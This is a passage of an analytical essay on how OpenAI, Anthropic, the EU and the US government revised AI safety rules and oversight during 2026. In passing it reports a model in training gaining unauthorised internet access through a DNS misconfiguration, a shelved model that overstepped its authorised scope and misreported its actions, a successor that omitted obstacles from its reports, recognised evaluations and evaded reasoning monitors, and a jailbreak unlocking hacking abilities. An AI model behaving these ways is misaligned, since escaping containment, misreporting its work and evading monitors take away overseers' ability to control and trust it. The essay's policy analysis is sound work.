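Most of this was single-loop learning, in that OpenAI kept training and testing models much as before but with stronger isolation and more monitoring. In August it described network controls designed so that no single compromise would give a model unauthorised internet access. On 20 September a model in training got limited access through a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that turns web names into numerical addresses. According to the Chinese news site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

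OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a risk is acceptable, as used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI called this an aspiration and admitted that it would be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. But the proposal would shift the burden of proof again, because developers would have to show that training a model is safe even if it has a dangerous ability, whereas the "cannot rule out" standard requires them to show that it lacks one.

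By 18 November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use, and another before public release. It had also decided to train frontier models without live internet access. These changes are closer to double-loop learning because OpenAI had changed its view of when a model becomes dangerous enough to need a review.

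On 28 September, OpenAI also confirmed that it would not release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI's reasons were that the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorised scope or at telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

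Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because it stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI tries to forecast misaligned behaviour before release. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on doing this by simulating deployment with traffic from the company's own use of Codex, its coding tool.

In October OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. The new version puts what people intend ahead of the literal wording of their instructions, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version. After changing a written rule, a developer still has to find a way to train it into the model and then test whether the training worked.

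### What OpenAI released in November

GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, is more capable and more restricted than GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's test on recent flaws in V8 and Chrome, it ran its own code on the target in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI tightened the default limits so much that the new model is less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

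OpenAI classifies both models as Critical, so its scale does not show the improvement. The company dropped the scale's two lowest levels in 2025 and has no level above Critical to separate its most capable models. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, suggests that perhaps there should be one. There is room for it, since in tests by the security firm Irregular, no model could break into a fully protected target or solve any of the 15 hardest challenges.

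Compared with GPT-6 Astra, the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The omissions resemble one of the reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. The new model may still have been much better than GPT-6.1 in this respect, or OpenAI may have accepted a lower standard. Comparing the two models could show which explanation is right, but the reported comparisons are with GPT-6.

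### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic loosened one of its safety rules before OpenAI started tightening its own. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, contained a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

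This was arguably a case of learning. A pause by one company reduces the danger only if others don't quickly build the same thing with weaker safeguards. Anthropic couldn't know in 2023 how many capable rivals it would have in 2026, or whether they would make promises it could rely on. OpenAI had said in April 2025 that it might adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Outsiders may also learn more from regular risk reports than from a pledge the company never has to act on.

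There is a case that Anthropic changed its pledge to avoid having to keep it. A pledge is meant to bind a company when keeping it would hurt its business. Pausing would hurt most when a rival is close behind, but the new policy lets Anthropic continue in that situation. The company also judges for itself whether its lead is significant. The timing was awkward too, because version 3.0 took effect on the day Anthropic first opened Mythos to its employees. Rewriting a policy takes months, so this may be a coincidence, but the company would struggle to show that the model had no influence.

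Argyris and Schön's distinction can't settle the argument, because an organisation that learns and one that changes its rules to suit itself both change the standard. What the new evidence was about helps to tell them apart. Anthropic had learned more about its competitors, but nothing it had learned about its models made a missing safeguard less dangerous, and the early signs from Mythos suggested the danger was greater. The revision may have been sensible strategy, but it weakened the assurance for people who had relied on the pledge. Anthropic could have reduced the damage by stating the exception in 2023, when readers could have taken it into account.

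It also helps to check whether a company ever changes its rules or plans to its own disadvantage. OpenAI's changes after July slowed its research and used up computing power, which makes them easier to accept as learning, although OpenAI made them under intense public scrutiny. Anthropic later delayed a training run even though its policy no longer required it to, so dropping the pledge didn't mean it would never slow down.

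### Measuring their own acceleration

Developers also need to know how much AI is speeding up their own research, because that affects how soon the next shift will arrive. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets thresholds for this. A model reaches High in self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. One way to reach Critical is to cut the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024, and keep it there for several months. OpenAI might train several new generations before it could confirm that this had happened.

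GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released at the High level. Tests of the model included finding out from code and logs why a real OpenAI experiment had failed, and reducing the time needed to train a small language model. Mowshowitz thinks such tests are not enough on their own for a clear picture, but are adequate when combined with the staff's experience of using the model.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development led by its model, under human supervision, had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and models tend to overestimate how often they succeed at coding tasks. A constant bias would distort the trend less than the level, but a new model may rate work differently from the last one.

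Anthropic has nevertheless found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. Even if Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, the company would finish everything in 74% of the time, or only 1.35 times as fast. To double its pace in this way, Claude would have to do half of the work instantly. Experiments also need computing power, so a company with twice as many ideas but the same number of chips would have to delay testing some of the ideas.

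Most of the range Anthropic estimated for its acceleration in April was above a doubling, but the estimate came from a few recent models, so it may not show a sustained acceleration. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic's trend line could also have bent because the company was catching up with OpenAI in resources and capabilities. If so, the curve could flatten once Anthropic caught up, even if AI's contribution to research kept growing.

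### What researchers expected

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI to go from helping with code to doing research on its own. They disagreed about how soon this would happen and whether today's methods would be enough.

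People at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One participant with experience of a frontier company attributed the difference to having seen, from the inside, earlier objections turn out to be wrong. Others pointed out that believers are more likely to join such companies, which also have a reason to exaggerate to investors. An academic who raises the subject risks looking like "a bit of a crackpot". When the same people have seen more evidence and have more to gain from a belief, it is hard to tell which explains their confidence.

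The sample was small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. A language model sorted the answers into some of the categories.

Some of the expectations can already be compared with events. Several participants pointed to METR's time horizon as a measure of progress, and one thought reaching 40 hours might take another five doublings. GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model at the time of the interviews, was a little over four doublings short of 40 hours. METR tested Mythos the following March, and if its measurement of at least 16 hours is right, Mythos was nearly three doublings ahead of GPT-5.

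The researchers' expectations about secrecy have held up less well so far. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half expected companies to reserve models that could speed up AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. OpenAI has since offered such a model to anyone with a ChatGPT subscription. Some participants had predicted that companies would sell a weaker version and keep the best one for themselves. Customers have no reliable way to check whether this is happening.

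The participants also disagreed about red lines, which are limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments. One said that a red line could hold back useful work if set too early and would be useless if set too late. Another argued that more concrete red lines have less to do with the danger that prompted them. For example, OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, which is close to the real concern, but two honest evaluators could disagree about whether a model has crossed it. A threshold of 100% on ExploitBench would be easy to verify, but a model could reach it by having seen the answers.

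## How regulators revise rules and oversight

OpenAI could change its training rules within weeks of the Hugging Face attack because a few executives had the authority to. Government officials have to notice a problem, agree on what it means and find a legal power that covers it. Official policy on AI therefore tends to stay the same for a long time and then change a great deal at once.

### Why policy moves in steps

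The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones described this pattern in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). Legislators can attend to only a few subjects at a time, so they leave most of them to small groups of specialists who share a view of them. Policy changes little until something damages that view and draws in other institutions. Critics of American nuclear power took their doubts about safety to the courts, Congress and state regulators, and within a few years the industry lost much of the official support it had enjoyed for decades.

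Suppose the gap between the rules and the technology grows by one unit a month, and legislators act only when it reaches 12 because acting takes a lot of effort. They do nothing for eleven months and then make a change of 12 units. Critics would accuse them of delay in the eleventh month, and someone who saw only the twelfth might accuse them of overreacting. If the law then takes two years to write, it will be 24 units out of date when it takes effect, unless someone can adjust it in the meantime.

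Many alarming events change nothing. Alston, Melo and colleagues (2016), in *A Conceptual Framework for Understanding Critical Transitions*, argue that a surprising outcome opens a "window of opportunity" because powerful organisations become less sure which rules produce which results. Someone then has to persuade those organisations to adopt a new belief, and further reforms have to support it. Most windows pass without this happening, and it is hard to tell at the time which ones matter. The theory is about the development of whole countries, such as Brazil and Argentina, so it applies only loosely to a single area of regulation. But it is a reason to check whether officials who responded to AI had changed their beliefs or only their immediate behaviour.

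### How general-purpose models entered the EU AI Act

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by how they are used. Software that screens job applicants would be high-risk, for example, while a spam filter would face no new duties. The proposal had no category for a model that could do both, although OpenAI had released GPT-3 ten months earlier.

This began to change before ChatGPT came out. The member states' negotiators had a draft article on general-purpose systems by November 2021, at first mainly to exempt their developers. In December 2022 the governments agreed on a position that would have extended some of the high-risk duties to these systems. ChatGPT had been released only six days earlier, much too late to have prompted that position.

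ChatGPT probably had more influence on the later changes to the EU's AI Act. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put duties on the developers of the underlying models, regardless of how their customers used them. In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed this and proposed a code of conduct instead. In December the negotiators agreed on two tiers of duties. All developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The EU adopted the Act in June 2024, and these duties began to apply in August 2025. Without ChatGPT, the Act would probably still have covered general-purpose systems, but with weaker duties.

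Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Engineers often estimate that total with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it takes 1.2 × 10^25, and the developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks. The threshold mainly determines who has to make the case, since the developer of a model above it can argue that the model is an exception, and the Commission can put a model below it in the upper tier on evidence such as benchmark results or the number of users.

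A developer can calculate how much computing training will use before it starts, but can't do the same for a model's hacking ability. Computing is a loose proxy for ability, though. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, after three years a model at the threshold would be as capable as one that had needed 27 times as much computing at the start. The threshold also excludes computing used to answer questions, so the two settings that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't have counted toward it.

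The EU's legislators expected the number to become outdated. The Commission can change it through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states object within three months, or within six if either asks for more time. The Act itself took 38 months from proposal to adoption. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.2 months, METR's 80% time horizon would grow nearly threefold in six months and about 500-fold in 38 months, though a single trend is unlikely to last that long.

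In 2026, as models were improving quickly, the EU postponed a different part of the Act, the duties for high-risk AI. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus moved these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, the technical standards for compliance weren't ready, and some member states hadn't named the authorities that would enforce the duties. The Commission also wanted to reduce costs for European companies. These reasons were unrelated to AI capabilities, and the duties on general-purpose models stayed in place. Still, a bank that uses a frontier model to score loan applicants has 16 more months before the high-risk duties apply, and it may change models several times before then.

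### Washington's response to Mythos

The United States had no comparable federal law when Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026. In 2023 President Biden had ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office.

Mythos drew in new institutions, much as Baumgartner and Jones would have predicted. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. But by 17 April, when Amodei visited the White House, the administration was seeking wider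 access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). Twelve days later, Axios reported that the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the Pentagon's label.

The administration was less keen on others having access. In *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*, Lowenkron and Anderson quote an official who said that same evening that the White House opposed giving the model to more companies. The plan would have added about 70, for a total of roughly 120, and The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that the objections were about security and computing capacity. In *AI #167*, Mowshowitz called this a veto and thought companies would probably no longer be free to release frontier models whenever they wanted. But on 2 June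 Anthropic said it had added another 150 organisations, more than twice the number the White House had opposed.

In early May officials were considering a rule requiring government clearance before some frontier models could be released. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared this to the review of new drugs, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. Mowshowitz thought such a rule was the worst option available, unless the aim was to pause AI development in America. Trump was wary of even much milder measures, and on 21 May he cancelled the signing of a voluntary scheme because he feared it would endanger the country's lead over China.

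The US president signed a revised executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June, eight weeks after the Mythos announcement. It gives agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. A rejected earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmarking process. The order states that its section on frontier models doesn't authorise any mandatory licensing.

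Officials could now examine a model before most outsiders, if its developer agreed. In April, CISA had relied on a briefing. But the order gave officials no power to stop a release, and outsiders couldn't judge whether the NSA had set its threshold correctly. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) was still urging the White House, in a coalition letter, to publish the framework.

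### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government issued a separate directive restricting access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was a new model for general use, with the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5 but more safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June and barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. GovConWire reports that Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time.

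The Commerce Department had based the directive on its power over exports. American law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even if the person is in the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known use of export controls of this kind. In practice, it required Anthropic to have a licence for models it had already released. That was hard to reconcile with the spirit of the June order but didn't formally contradict it, because the order's disclaimer covered only its section on frontier models.

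The argument was about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies testing Fable 5 found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic said the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also said that if officials applied the same standard to everyone, no company could release a frontier model. The two accounts may describe different findings. The directive gave no details of the security concern, so outsiders had little evidence for judging between them.

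On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to what the company called a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to Fortune (2026). Four days later it lifted all the controls in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Bove (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release and to work with other companies on a common score for jailbreak severity. But Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what technical or policy changes had satisfied the department.

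The reversal doesn't prove that the directive was a mistake. Suppose officials suspend a model whenever they see a 10% chance of a serious flaw. Even if their estimates are accurate, they will lift nine suspensions in ten after finding nothing serious. Whether that is a good policy depends on how much harm the tenth suspension prevents and how much disruption the other nine cause. The disruption was large in this case, since Anthropic says hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5.

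The procedure is easier to criticise. Anthropic had no published standard to meet, and it accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law. The episode also gave officials influence they didn't formally have. In late June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers at the government's request. OpenAI had good reason to agree, because it had just seen a competitor lose its best product overnight.

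### Kimi K3, which nobody could recall

The Commerce Department could remove Fable 5 by writing to one American company. It had no such option with Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model that came out on 16 July and pushed down rival laboratories' share prices. Once people have downloaded the weights, neither the developer nor a government can switch off every copy.

Kimi K3 therefore doesn't clearly support either side of the argument about controls. If a Chinese laboratory can come close to the best American models, holding back an American model gains only a little time. But a few months may be enough for a bank to repair its software, which was the reason for limiting Mythos.

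The government can still restrict the American companies that host Chinese models, or limit Chinese laboratories' access to chips. A hosting ban would stop an American hospital from renting the model from a cloud provider, but it wouldn't stop a foreign attacker from running a copy. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects the new Congress to look more closely at the hosting of Chinese open-weight models. Chip controls take longer to work and affect only later models. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule about a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Kimi K3 may have had little influence on the rule, because Washington was by then in an uproar over Nvidia's dealings with China.

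### The accord of 29 September

By September officials were also dealing with AI agents that had broken into other companies' systems. On 14 September Trump said the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world was a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). On 29 September he signed a one-page safety accord with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia.

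The companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, and specifically to ensure they don't hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks the controls, then an outside auditor or evaluator does, and an independent committee of the board receives both sets of reports. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that none of this is legally enforceable. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign.

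Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the document names no common auditor or testing method, so a clean report from one company may mean less than one from another. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit outside evaluators, so the accord added most at the other companies, especially xAI, whose owner had been vague about what he would do. It also made the promises common knowledge. But it sets no penalty for breaking them and no limit on the pace of development, so a company would still gain as much as before by pressing on while its rivals slowed down.

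The administration's beliefs had changed less than its activity suggests. It now accepted that frontier models could threaten national security and that someone outside the company should examine them, but it still seemed to think that binding rules would make the country lose its lead. In Alston and colleagues' terms, a window for change had opened without changing this core belief.

### An estimate that needs no vote

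The UK's AISI can change its forecast without a new law or a president's signature. In February 2026, it cut its estimate of how long it takes for the length of cyber tasks AI can complete to double, from 8 months to 4.7. If a government expects to need new defences once AI can complete cyber tasks eight times as long as today's, which takes three doublings, the new estimate cuts its time to prepare from two years to about 14 months.

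By May, Mythos and GPT-5.5 had exceeded the faster trend too, and AISI did well to publish the miss. Two surprises in the same direction are consistent with slow updating, as with the economic forecasters whose revisions were too small, but two are too few to show a habit.

AISI has no power to stop a release, however, so a better estimate helps only if a minister, a bank or a developer acts on it. A technical body also depends on the government that pays for it. The US counterpart, which began as the AI Safety Institute, was making voluntary testing agreements with developers in the spring. It has since been renamed for the second time, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. WilmerHale expects Congress to ask whether recent changes in the center's leadership and staffing have affected its capacity and independence. The June order left the NSA, which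 does much of its work in secret, to decide which models to cover.

### Too late and too much

Critics accused the US government of being too slow and of going too far, sometimes in the same week. The responses differed greatly in speed and in how long they lasted:

| Response | Main signal | Time to response | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties on model developers | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 32 months until they applied | Binding |
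| US executive order | Mythos, April 2026 | 8 weeks | Voluntary |
| Suspension of Fable 5 | Reported jailbreak | Unknown | Lifted after 18 days |
| White House accord | Agents' attacks, summer 2026 | 2 to 3 months | Voluntary |
| AISI's 4.7-month estimate | New test results | 3 months after its last estimate | Exceeded by May 2026 |

When Trump signed the June order, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". The criticism is partly fair. Models had been getting better at hacking for more than a year before Mythos, and Anthropic briefed senior officials before it announced the model. The old reporting duty wouldn't have stopped anyone from releasing Mythos, but it would have given officials some practice with developers' test results.

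Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order a step in the right direction but had the opposite worry. He thought it gave the NSA's director so much discretion that the government could "weaponize" it against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic. Ten days later the government suspended Anthropic's models. The Commerce Department used a different power, and several companies had reportedly found a real workaround, so the suspension doesn't show that the fight with Anthropic was the motive, though nobody could rule that out without a published standard.

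Officials may have both acted too late and overreached, because the delay made overreach more likely. If they had had a clear threshold and graded powers by June, they could have ordered Anthropic to fix the flaw within a week or to switch off some functions in the meantime. Instead they used an export rule written for other purposes. The EU, by contrast, has the process, but building it took so long that the duties reached developers almost three years after the product that gave them impetus.

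### Congress after the November elections

As of 1 December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on the safety of frontier models. The main candidate is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), it would require developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review. WLRN reports that the bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk". That would put a power like the one used on Fable 5 into statute, and courts could then review how officials used it.

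In September, Republican Jay Obernolte, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. The Democrats then won both chambers. Lau and colleagues report that his Democratic co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, is now reworking the bill and may go ahead without him. Her version would add requirements to disclose and audit the use of AI systems to help build new models.

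The Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate when the new Congress meets in January. That is four short of the 60 votes most bills need in the Senate. To override a presidential veto, they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* says the Democrats also disagree among themselves about licensing and liability, and that many of their proposals may not become law before the 2028 elections.

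Attitudes to state laws have moved further. In 2025 Republicans wanted a ten-year ban on states enforcing AI laws, then shortened it to five years, but the Senate rejected the idea 99 to 1 (Lima-Strong, 2025, *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium*). Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft package would have placed a three-year block on state rules about how companies build models. Trahan's new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one.

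It is hard to say how much of this is a response to what AI can do. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56% of voters in one exit poll said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Because the question combined the two, a voter angry about an electricity bill would give the same answer as one frightened by the attack on Hugging Face. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, which suggests that many of them were concerned about electricity bills.

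The election didn't undo any of the president's earlier actions. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) points out that the June order still stands. The accord still depends on the companies' goodwill. The Democrats' immediate gain is the power to investigate. Their committee leaders in the House have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. The companies can decline for now, but from January the same members will be able to issue subpoenas.
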